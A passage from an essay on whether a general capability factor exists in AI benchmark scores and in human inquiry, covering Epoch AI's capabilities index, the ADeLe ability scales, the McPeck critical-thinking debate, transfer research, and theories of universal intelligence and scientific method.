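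In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the general dimension accounted for about half of the variation, and only one other dimension was distinguishable from chance, and only barely. Models that scored high on this second dimension were good at working as agents but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and the gains apparently had not carried over to mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

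That weakness did not last, as Claude's part in the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. But this does not settle whether there is one general ability, because Claude could have improved at mathematics through general progress or through deliberate training on it.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a third possibility about people in 1916. Suppose there are thousands of small, unrelated skills, and each test uses a random selection of them. If one test uses 81% of the skills and another uses 64%, their scores will have a correlation of √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a general ability would produce the same correlation, although no such ability exists here. The idea is plausible for language models, since nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand the question, follow instructions and recall facts.

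Epoch AI suggests a test that might decide between these explanations, which more correlations of the same kind cannot do. The test is to find a skill that no developer has trained for and check whether models with high general scores are better at it, but outsiders rarely know what developers have trained for. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, August 2026) still treats the reason for the correlations as an open question. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have used in training. Models also did nearly as well at building large programs in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that some ability carries over to unfamiliar material, but both come from tasks with checkable answers.

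Under either explanation, an evaluator can for now predict a model's score on one familiar benchmark from its scores on others. The explanations have different implications for a new kind of task. If general ability is deep, a short test could predict much of how well models will do on that task. If general ability is contingent, models could do poorly on the task until a developer decides to work on it, and a broad test would need to keep adding new subjects to find such gaps.

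### Putting every model on one scale

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It uses these correlations to build a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

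1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, or ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

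Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks. If model A was tested on one benchmark, model C on another and model B on both, B's results show how the two benchmarks compare in difficulty. This lets Epoch AI follow progress across years in which individual benchmarks became too easy. But the link works only if both benchmarks measure the same ability, so the index assumes a general factor and cannot be evidence for one.

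Epoch AI fixes the units of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. An August 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. If Epoch AI stretched the top of the scale and changed the shape of the curves to match, the index would fit the scores just as well.

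Stretching the scale would keep the models in the same order but change how fast progress appears to be. This is a serious problem for one of the index's main uses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using such scores to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, which might mean that AI has begun to automate AI research. An acceleration on this scale is therefore more convincing if it also appears in a quantity with natural units, such as the cost of completing a job.

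A single number also hides specialisation. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model that is excellent in one field and poor elsewhere may get a low ECI, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 would be as good at mathematics as expected of a generally stronger model.

### Eighteen abilities instead of one

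The ADeLe method starts from a list of abilities instead of extracting them from correlations. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, awareness of what one does not know, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Two of the 18 measure other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person.

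A written guide describes the levels of each scale, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. For example, predicting where someone will look for a marble that was moved without their knowledge may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in reasoning about quantities. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people agreed on.

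To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other scale has a higher level and plot the model's success rate against the level required. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model from 2024, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% on the questions used to measure it. Repeating the level 5 questions hundreds of times would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The ability also stays the same when other models are added to the analysis, unlike a factor score or an ECI.

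The resulting profiles are uneven. Among the 15 models tested, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, were stronger in logic, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that newer models were generally better than older ones, but not on every ability.

Models can have uneven ability profiles and still differ along a single general factor. Suppose one model scores 2, 3 and 4 on three abilities and another scores 3, 4 and 5. The second model is better at everything, and a factor analysis of many such models would find a single factor. But because factor analysis describes only how models differ from each other, it would not show that they all score lowest on the first ability, which their profiles do show.

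Profiles can explain and predict individual failures. A model with level 2 in some ability will probably fail a question that requires level 4, however strong it is in other abilities. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict from a question's levels whether the model would answer it correctly. Microsoft describes the results as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, but the 0.882 in a chart from the ADeLe Team is a different measure. It is the chance that the program rates a question GPT-4o got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. On kinds of task the programs had not seen, the figure was 0.851 for GPT-4o and 0.732 for a small Llama model, which was the lowest.

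The method has its own weaknesses. People chose the 18 abilities, and another group might have chosen differently. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial list matters little if researchers then test which scales predict performance. Some scales also overlap, since questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logic too. The published profiles cover only text questions and models that are now well behind the best ones. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help extend the scales to newer models and agents.

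### Can any set of tests show general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through rooms of particular things until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare the museum to ImageNet and GLUE (a collection of language tasks), benchmarks that many researchers treated as measures of general progress.

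Raji and colleagues start from the fact that every dataset is finite and was made by particular people for particular purposes. Designers have often chosen tasks because the data was available, without a theory of what general understanding would involve. A larger collection of tasks has the same limits. A high score therefore shows that a system can do those tasks, but the test can't support a claim of general ability. Raji and colleagues would rather see benchmarks used for specific, stated purposes.

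The factor evidence contradicts the strongest version of this argument, that we can learn nothing from a score about tasks outside the test. Zhu predicted most of the variation in scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis, and the ADeLe predictions worked fairly well on new kinds of task. A finite sample can support wider conclusions, as in opinion polling.

But Zhu's hidden benchmarks came from the same leaderboard as the other eleven, so the result supports conclusions only about the kind of benchmarks that AI researchers build and run. Nobody has listed all the tasks that general ability is supposed to cover, let alone drawn a random sample from them. Raji and colleagues are right on this point, and a larger set of similar benchmarks would not answer their objection.

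The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis also misses any ability that every model in a sample has, or that every model lacks, because the ability does not contribute to the differences between them. In the October study of AI-written research papers, for example, a pass-or-fail score would have given all nine agents zero. A factor analysis could not have used that result, even though it revealed a weakness that all the agents shared.

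None of these factor studies included long open-ended tasks such as the shadow evaluations, so it is unknown how closely performance on such tasks follows the general factor. Researchers could find out by giving many models the same open-ended tasks and comparing the results with their benchmark scores. They would need several tasks per model, because unreliable scores make correlations look smaller than they are. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. Suppose skill at open-ended research has a true correlation of 0.8 with general ability. With one task per model and a reliability of 0.2, as in the earlier example, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.36 and might wrongly conclude that research is largely a separate ability. Using sixteen tasks per model would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the observed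 correlation to about 0.72.

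## Do people have a general skill of inquiry, or only skill in particular subjects?

A general factor shows that scores on different tests are correlated, but not what high scorers are good at. They may be good at inquiry, which means framing a question, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and revising conclusions in an unfamiliar subject. How well a result in one subject predicts results in another depends on whether people have this general skill or only separate skills in chemistry, history and so on.

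Philosophers of education have argued about this for decades, mostly as a question about critical thinking. Generalists hold that thinking skill is largely the same across subjects, while specifists think it is largely specific to each.

### Dewey's five steps

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the classic account of inquiry as a single pattern. In *How We Think* (1910), he took three small puzzles from his students' class papers. One student noticed it was 12.20, remembered a one o'clock appointment more than a hundred streets away, and compared the streetcar, the elevated railway and the subway for getting there. Another wondered why a long white pole stuck out from the deck of a ferry. The third washed some glasses in hot suds, stood them upside down on a plate, and saw bubbles form outside the rims and then move inside.

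Dewey found the same five steps in each case. A person feels a difficulty, works out what it is, thinks of a possible solution, reasons about what would follow from it, and then observes or experiments to decide whether to accept it. The ferry passenger first took the pole for a flagpole, but it was nearly horizontal and had no rope. An ornament or a wireless aerial seemed unlikely, since even tugboats carried such poles. If the pole showed the pilot which way the boat was pointing, the pilot would need to see it, and it was placed within the pilot's view.

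The student with the glasses then tested whether cold air had entered them and expanded in their heat. The student shook some glasses to let cold air in and held others mouth downward to keep it out. Bubbles appeared only on the glasses that contained cold air.

Dewey applied this pattern to more than household puzzles. According to *Dewey's Continuing Relevance to Thinking in Education*, he thought historical, mathematical and aesthetic inquiry use different techniques but share the same general features. Harris (2014), in *John Dewey's Dual Theory of Inquiry*, warns against reducing Dewey's theory to the shared pattern, because Dewey also distinguished scientific inquiry from common sense.

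Inquiries in different subjects may follow the same pattern, but that doesn't prove they use the same skill. Every journey has a departure, a route and an arrival, but a good sailor may be a poor mountaineer. Dewey remarked that the puzzle about the bubbles would hardly have occurred to anyone without some scientific training, so knowledge matters even at the first step. He also thought that no fixed rules could tell people how far to take each step, and that a trained mind judges this well from case to case. Later philosophers disagreed about whether such judgement carries over from one subject to another.

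### McPeck's argument against a general skill

Ennis (1962), in *A Concept of Critical Thinking*, defined critical thinking as "the correct assessing of statements" and divided it into 12 aspects that researchers could use to develop tests. This covers only part of what Dewey meant by inquiry, because it starts with statements someone else has produced. Courses in critical thinking still spread, and Paul (1985), in *McPeck's Mistakes*, noted that every student in the California State University system by then had to take one to graduate.

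John McPeck, a Canadian philosopher of education, thought such courses rested on a confusion. His 1981 book, *Critical Thinking and Education*, begins with the observation that thinking is always about something in particular, never about "everything in general". He concluded that "critical thinking" does not refer to a skill unless a subject is specified, and that a teacher who claims simply to teach it is making an empty claim.

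McPeck also held that each field has its own standards for good reasons. In *Paul's Critique of Critical Thinking and Education* (1985), he wrote that a critical mathematician has a different kind of knowledge and skill from a critical historian. For example, a mathematician wants a proof, while a historian has to ask who wrote a document and why.

Ennis objected that McPeck had offered no empirical evidence. McPeck replied in *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs* (1984) that anyone who believes in a general skill has to prove that it exists, as with ghosts or unicorns. He compared the idea to being "generally speedy". People can be fast at running, typing or changing mufflers, but nobody supposes that a single skill of speed underlies them all. He added that describing an achievement doesn't identify the ability behind it. A person can reach a summit by climbing or by helicopter,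 and can likewise evaluate evidence correctly in many ways.

The comparison with speed gives us a reason to ask for evidence of a general skill, but not to call the idea incoherent. We could find out whether fast runners tend to be fast typists, and if they did, we could sensibly call them generally fast. McPeck's point about achievements is better. Two people may spot the same flaw in an experiment, one because she knows a rule about control groups and the other because he once made the same mistake in his own laboratory.

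McPeck did cite some psychology. J. P. Guilford had found no common core to all problem solving, and Jonathan Evans concluded in a 1982 review that adults' reasoning depended heavily on its content. McPeck also pointed to the AI research of his day, which was making more progress by giving programs knowledge than by giving them general strategies. Today's language models complicate that example, since they have enormous knowledge and also work across many subjects. He allowed one possible exception to his thesis, general intelligence as IQ tests measure it. That is a big concession if he denies that any general reasoning ability exists, but it weakens his case against courses less, because they aim to teach a skill rather than raise intelligence.

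### The generalists' replies

Harvey Siegel, another philosopher of education, replied that McPeck's first argument would rule out skills that plainly exist. A cyclist always rides some particular bicycle, but cycling is still a general skill. Paul made the same point about writing. Nobody can write without writing about something, but schools still teach composition.

McPeck answered that writing and thinking are different concepts, and that a student can't write well about a topic without understanding it. That is true, but a student who understands a topic can still organise an essay badly, so a composition teacher still has something to teach. The fact that thinking is always about something therefore does little to settle whether inquiry is a general skill, which depends on how much of the skill stays the same when the subject changes.

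Ennis and Siegel held that some standards of reasoning are the same across subjects. A contradiction is a fault in both physics and history, and in both a reason has to bear on the conclusion. Whether induction has universal rules is a separate dispute. McPeck thought such general rules were true but trivial. Adler (1991), in *Critical Thinking, A Deflated Defense*, replies that a truism is useless only to people who already find it obvious. Many students, for instance, don't follow the simple advice to look for an argument's conclusion first.

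*The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction*, an appendix to a teaching handbook, compares a general course to a golf practice tee, where players learn a swing that works on any golf course. The comparison assumes that moving from economics to history is like moving from one golf course to another, which McPeck denies. If it is more like moving from golf to tennis, most of the practice won't carry over.

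Paul's other objection is that real problems cross the boundaries between fields. He asks which subject alcoholism belongs to, given that people can see it as a disease, a crime, a moral failing or an escape. He also describes arguing with an acquaintance about the American invasion of Grenada. The argument soon expanded to include international law, the history of the CIA, the reliability of the press and the nature of democracy. No specialist could have settled it, because the two of them disagreed about how these subjects were related.

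McPeck agreed that most real problems cross fields, but thought that each specific question still calls for a specific kind of knowledge. For example, it is a question for sociology how common alcoholism is in an age group, and a question for psychology why people become alcoholics. A broad education provides several kinds of knowledge, which McPeck compared to the limbs of a crab, each with its own job.

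The comparison to limbs leaves out whatever coordinates them. A judge sentencing an alcoholic may need some sociology, psychology and ethics, but also has to decide how much weight to give each. This weighing is the best candidate for a general skill in Paul's argument. But Paul gave only examples of it, which don't show that someone who weighs things well in one dispute will do so in another.

### What the skill is, and whether anyone can teach it

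This debate involves questions about what good thinking consists of and about transfer, which means using something learned in one setting to do better in another. Transfer between very different settings is called far transfer.

In a 1989 article, Ennis separated three claims behind the view that critical thinking is subject-specific. The conceptual claim is that the idea of a general thinking skill makes no sense, because thinking is always about something. The epistemological claim is that fields differ in what they count as a good reason. The domain claim, a psychological one, is that people need to know a subject to think well about it, and that what they learn in one subject doesn't easily transfer to another. Ennis saw valuable insights in the epistemological and domain claims, but he found all three too vague about what counts as a subject, field or domain.

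The conceptual and epistemological claims are about what the skill is, and so are the replies about bicycles, contradictions and alcoholism. The domain claim is largely about transfer, which has to be tested by experiment. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. People might differ in a general ability that no course can improve. Or there might be no single skill, only separate principles that are worth teaching because each is useful in many subjects.

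Adler takes roughly this last position. He agrees with McPeck that there is no single skill of critical thinking, but denies that this makes the courses pointless. He thinks a course is justified if its content is intellectually respectable and general, makes students significantly better at other subjects or at being citizens, and benefits them more than what they would otherwise have studied. By 1990, McPeck was describing his disagreement with the standard approach as largely about teaching.

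Adler takes seriously one of McPeck's practical worries, that general courses sacrifice depth for breadth. The exercises in most of the textbooks he knew were much easier than the material in ordinary courses. A student could do well on them and still be unable to criticise a difficult argument in economics.

### A false choice?

Davies (2006), in *An 'infusion' approach to critical thinking*, argued that critical thinking can be partly general and partly subject-specific, so the debate rests on a false choice. He was replying to Tim Moore, who in 2004 had cautiously sided with those who think it is subject-specific. Davies preferred "infusion", in which students learn general principles of reasoning and apply them within their own subjects. He cited the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe, who considers such principles necessary for critical thinking but not sufficient.

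Moore returned to the subject in 2011 with interviews of about six academics in each of three disciplines. The philosophers he quoted were concerned with whether a conclusion follows, the historians with how to build a picture of the past from sources, and the literary scholars with how a text comes to have value. Moore concluded that students need "metacritique", the flexibility to move between different ways of being critical. His conclusion is less specifist than it sounds, because the ability to recognise which kind of criticism a situation calls for would itself be general.

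*Critical thinking and the disciplines reconsidered* (Davies, 2013) objects that Moore showed only that academics use the term "critical thinking" in different ways. People in different countries also talk about human rights in different ways, but it doesn't follow that there are no universal human rights. This is a good objection to Moore's evidence, because academics may not think the way they say they do.

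Davies then made a much stronger claim, that general reasoning can capture everything critical in a discipline's way of thinking. One example is the opening of Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger*, where the narrator reports that his mother died today, or perhaps yesterday. Davies diagrams the reader's reasoning: loving sons normally feel grief, this one expresses none, so he is insensitive. But the diagram records an inference the reader has already made. Davies admits that a very young reader might miss it for lack of experience, so logic alone isn't enough to produce it.

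Another of his examples weakens his case. He diagrams what he calls a celebrated passage of Shakespeare, in which the speaker argues that Hamlet must die and go before God. The diagram is clear, but the passage is a pastiche of phrases from *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Julius Caesar*. Anyone who knows the play well would notice this, but skill at diagramming arguments would not reveal it.

Smith (2002) argues in *Are There Domain-Specific Thinking Skills?* that a thinking skill isn't specific to a subject merely because someone uses it on that subject's material, and that much of our thinking relies on general know-how. But he identifies two kinds of skill that do belong to a subject. One consists mainly of applying factual knowledge, as when a doctor recognises a rare rash. The other involves tasks that exist only in that subject, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum.

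Davies is right that skill in inquiry can be partly general and partly specific to a subject. Most people on either side could accept this and still disagree about the proportions, which matter a great deal when designing a test.

### Tests of critical thinking

Researchers have tried to measure a general skill of inquiry since the 1930s, when they developed tests of it for an American study of progressive schools, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*. The best-known test is the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal. In one section, test-takers read a short passage and judge whether a proposed conclusion is true, probably true, probably false or false, or whether the passage gives too little information to tell.

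Suppose test-takers read that a town library began opening on Sundays and lent 20% more books that year than the year before. They must then judge the conclusion that Sunday opening caused the increase. If the answer key has "not enough information", which seems to be the right answer, a test-taker who knows that the library's lending normally changes by only 1% or 2% a year might reasonably choose "probably true" and lose marks because of that extra knowledge.

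McPeck argued in his 1981 book that tests of critical thinking largely measure reading comprehension and general knowledge. In 1984 he also attacked the basis for the five abilities that the Watson-Glaser test claims to measure. The test's manual takes them from a list by two other researchers, on the grounds that they "appear to be related to the concept of critical thinking". McPeck complained that one person's impression was being treated as fact by the next. This is a fair complaint about construct validity, because a list of plausible abilities is no evidence that the test measures them.

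McPeck also doubted that any test could be neutral between definitions of critical thinking. A Freudian therapist may call a patient cured once a neurosis no longer troubles them, while a behaviourist waits for the behaviour to stop, so no test of a cure would satisfy both. McPeck defined critical thinking as engaging in an activity with "reflective scepticism", and thought there were almost as many ways to do that as there are activities. He trusted direct inspection of a teaching programme more than test scores.

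Ennis, in *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests*, partly accepts the point about definitions. He advises teachers to check that a test is based on a defensible conception of critical thinking that they accept, then to weigh the arguments for its validity with students like theirs and take the test themselves. A test that passes these checks can still be useful, but someone with a different conception of critical thinking won't find its scores persuasive.

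Even simple test questions about reasoning can depend on subject knowledge. Davies describes a study in which 57 college students had to tell good arguments from bad ones and from bare assertions. One argument for having only two children was that this would help stabilise population growth, and another was that children are small. Without training, the students were right only 66% of the time. Noticing that "children are small" is a bad reason takes little expertise, so their errors suggest a weakness in reasoning. But recognising that the other reason is relevant requires some idea of how family size affects population.

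### Removing the subject

A test can keep prior knowledge from helping by using an invented subject. *Dynamic Problem Solving* (Greiff, Wüstenberg and Funke, 2012) describes MicroDYN, a series of small computer simulations with made-up or uninformative labels. Test-takers first change some inputs to see how they affect the outputs, then have to bring the outputs to target values in a few moves.

A simple system of this kind might have two inputs, u and v, and two outputs, A and B:

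A(next) = A + 2u
B(next) = B + u + 3v

If you raise both inputs by 1, B goes up by 4, but you can't tell how much each input contributed. If you raise only u by 1, A goes up by 2 and B by 1. If you raise only v by 1, B goes up by 3 and A doesn't change. To increase A by 4 and B by 8, you would set both inputs to 2. In some systems an output also changes by itself, which you can discover by leaving every input at zero.

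These tasks measure something useful, but perhaps nothing very different from intelligence. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Stadler and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance on various simulated problem-solving tasks. Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke found that MicroDYN scores helped predict students' school grades even after accounting for their scores on a reasoning test. But when Kretzschmar and colleagues used a broader set of intelligence tests in 2016, this added predictive power disappeared.

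MicroDYN also leaves out much of inquiry. The designers have already defined the problem and chosen the variables, so the test-taker starts at about the third of Dewey's five steps. The rules never change, and the test-taker can run experiments freely and see each result at once. The test doesn't remove every kind of relevant knowledge either, since a person who learned in a science class to vary one thing at a time has an obvious advantage.

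### Does training in one subject help in another?

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) ran the classic experiments on transfer, at a time when many teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general. The researchers had a few people practise judging the areas of small rectangles until they were much better at it, then tested them on different shapes of similar size and on larger rectangles. The improvement on the different shapes was about 44% as large as on the practised rectangles, and on the larger rectangles it was about 30% as large. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with a new task only as far as that task shares elements with the practised one.

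Judging areas is very different from inquiry, but more ambitious training has had similar results. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 24 studies, Sala and Gobet found that children who received chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on mathematics and other cognitive tests. However, few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so novelty could explain part of the gain. Sala and Gobet also found that better-designed studies of chess, music and memory training showed smaller effects. In a 2019 review of such research with colleagues, they estimated that far transfer was about zero after correcting for placebo effects and publication bias.

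The evidence from graduate training is more encouraging. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the start of their graduate courses and again two years later. One question was why the leading baseball batter often has an average of .450 after two weeks, though nobody has ever finished a season that high. The answer is that luck matters more in a small sample. The psychology students' scores on statistical and methodological questions rose by about 70% and the medical students' by about 25%, while the law and chemistry students hardly improved. On problems about conditional statements, such as those using "if" and "only if", the psychology, medical and law students all improved by roughly a third, and the chemistry students again did not.

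The students had chosen their own subjects, so some of the differences may come from the kind of person who studies psychology. But the pattern matches what each course teaches. Psychologists and doctors draw conclusions from messy data about people, whereas chemists can control their experiments much more tightly. The result supports McPeck's view that people learn to reason by studying real subjects, but counts against his view that what they learn applies only to those subjects, because many of the questions were about everyday life.

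What students learn probably explains the difference between chess and graduate psychology. Chess lessons give a child practice at thinking hard and a lot of knowledge about chess positions, neither of which is much use in algebra. A psychology student learns that small samples are unreliable, which is true of batting averages as well as experiments.

General courses in critical thinking try to teach such principles directly. Davies (2006) reports a study by Tom Solon that compared three college classes with similar starting scores. One class of 32 students had 40 hours of critical thinking lessons and more than 80 hours of homework. A psychology class of 30 had 10 hours of critical thinking as part of its normal course, and a rhetoric class of 33 had none. At the end, the first class was 7 points ahead of the rhetoric class on one of Ennis's tests. The psychology class was 3.6 points ahead,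 about half the advantage of the full course after 10 hours of lessons. But Solon compared whole classes, so other differences between them may have affected the results, and he measured the gain with the kind of test that McPeck rejected.

Abrami and colleagues (2015) combined 341 results from experiments on teaching critical thinking, all measured with standardised tests. The average gain was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all helped.

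A 2008 review by Abrami's group bears more directly on McPeck's advice to teach only the subjects. Courses that combined a subject with separate lessons on general principles had the largest average effect, 0.94, compared with 0.09 for courses that left students to absorb the principles from the subject. The gap was much smaller in the 2015 review, so its size is uncertain. McPeck could also reply that the tests favour students who have had lessons in what the tests measure.

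### What people seem to share

The school science investigations described earlier are closer to what Dewey meant by inquiry, because the children had to run experiments and draw conclusions from them. Their scores varied widely from one investigation to the next, but an average over enough investigations would have been reliable. Some children were therefore better than others across these investigations, though one or two tasks weren't enough to identify them.

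Overall, the evidence supports the view that people have a general skill of inquiry, but a limited one. They can learn principles such as varying one thing at a time or distrusting small samples, and use them in other subjects. There is little evidence that hard practice in one field improves thinking in general. People also need knowledge of a subject to come up with hypotheses worth testing and to recognise when a principle applies.

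The evidence is thinnest for the start of an inquiry, when people find and define the problem. Nearly all the tests and training studies give people a problem someone else has defined, and even the children in the science investigations received their questions from the researchers. Dewey thought examining the problem before trying to solve it was the essence of critical thinking. To show that this ability is general, researchers would have to let the same people find and define their own problems in several unfamiliar subjects.

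## Is there a general method of science that a test could capture?

Dewey thought inquiry follows the same pattern in every subject, while McPeck thought each field has its own standards for what counts as a good reason. Philosophers of science similarly disagree about whether scientists in different fields share a method. The answer affects how much an evaluator can infer about an AI system's research in economics from its research in chemistry.

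### The case for a shared method

The best-known candidate is hypothesis and test, which matches the last three of Dewey's five steps. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus straying from its expected path. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet would have to be, and found Neptune.

Another candidate is controlled comparison. A researcher gives a treatment to one group and withholds it from another. If the researcher forms the groups at random, they are unlikely to differ systematically in any other way, so the treatment probably explains a clear difference in results. This works for drugs, fertilisers and teaching methods.

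Bayesian updating is more general still, because it applies to any belief. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after new evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is how probable the hypothesis H seemed before the evidence E was considered, P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall. H becomes more probable if the evidence was more likely under H than overall. The formula is the same whether H is a hypothesis in astronomy or medicine.

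### Performance in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an extremely general mathematical definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

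The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. This measure is Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance, with every computable environment included as a task and simpler environments given more weight.

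Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers but gives 58 next. An intelligence test would mark 58 wrong, so it rewards people for using Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of defining intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

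On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have worked well would score higher.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so evaluators can only approximate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Scientific research is presumably among the more complex ones, so skill at it would hardly affect an agent's score.

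A deeper problem is that the ranking of agents can depend on the choice of reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure K. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in environment B, and another agent earns the reverse. If A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5, the first agent scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.12, and the second scores about 0.05. In a language where B takes 3 bits and A takes 5, the two scores swap.

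Legg and Hutter replied that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any computable way of behaving, some choice of machine gives it close to the maximum score. Another choice gives AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on the original machine, close to the minimum. They give a very large weight to a world that seems normal as long as the agent behaves in the favoured way, but never rewards it again once it does anything else.

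Nobody would choose such a machine for a real test, but Leike and Hutter know of no natural choice either, so they call the score entirely subjective. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) builds the dependence on the choice of machine into a theory of prediction. The theory measures how easily a learner can reach a piece of information from what it already has, so what counts as a simple explanation depends on what the learner already knows. For example, writing out *Hamlet* takes a whole book, but for someone who has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

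### Kuhn and Feyerabend on changing standards

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientific revolutions change the standards for a good theory along with the theories. Before Lavoisier, chemists expected a theory to explain why metals resemble each other. Phlogiston theory did this by supposing that all metals contain the same substance. Lavoisier's chemistry accounted better for weights but gave up that explanation. A chemist who used the old standard could reasonably have called this a step backwards.

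Kuhn later listed five values that scientists share when choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He did not think the choice was arbitrary, but these values can conflict, and scientists may apply them differently. Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it. It explained the general pattern of the planets' movements more simply, but calculating their positions took just as much work.

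The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further in 1975, arguing that scientists have made progress by breaking every rule of method. His main example was Galileo. A stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, which seemed to prove that the Earth doesn't move. Galileo kept the theory that the Earth moves and developed a new account of motion to explain why the stone lands there anyway.

These cases show that there is no rule of method that scientists must always follow. They are weaker evidence against rules as general advice, because Feyerabend chose cases in which breaking a rule worked. They don't show how often breaking a rule failed, just as one successful run by an AI agent doesn't show how often the agent fails.

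### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher John Norton argues more directly against a universal method in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), which compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Both have the same form, but chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first, while the second is very weak.

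Norton explains the difference by facts about the two materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. Norton holds that "all induction is local", meaning that every inference from evidence depends on some such fact, which he calls its material postulate.

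He argues that the supposedly universal methods also depend on local facts. For example, a hypothesis is supposed to gain support when its predictions come true. Euclid's geometry combined with Freud's psychology predicts that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, but measuring a triangle doesn't support Freud. We know this because we know that triangles have nothing to do with psychology.

Simplicity depends on the subject too. A scientist who can fit either a straight line or a more complicated curve to some data will usually choose the line. But if the data describe growth, the scientist will look for an exponential curve, because the laws of growth have that form.

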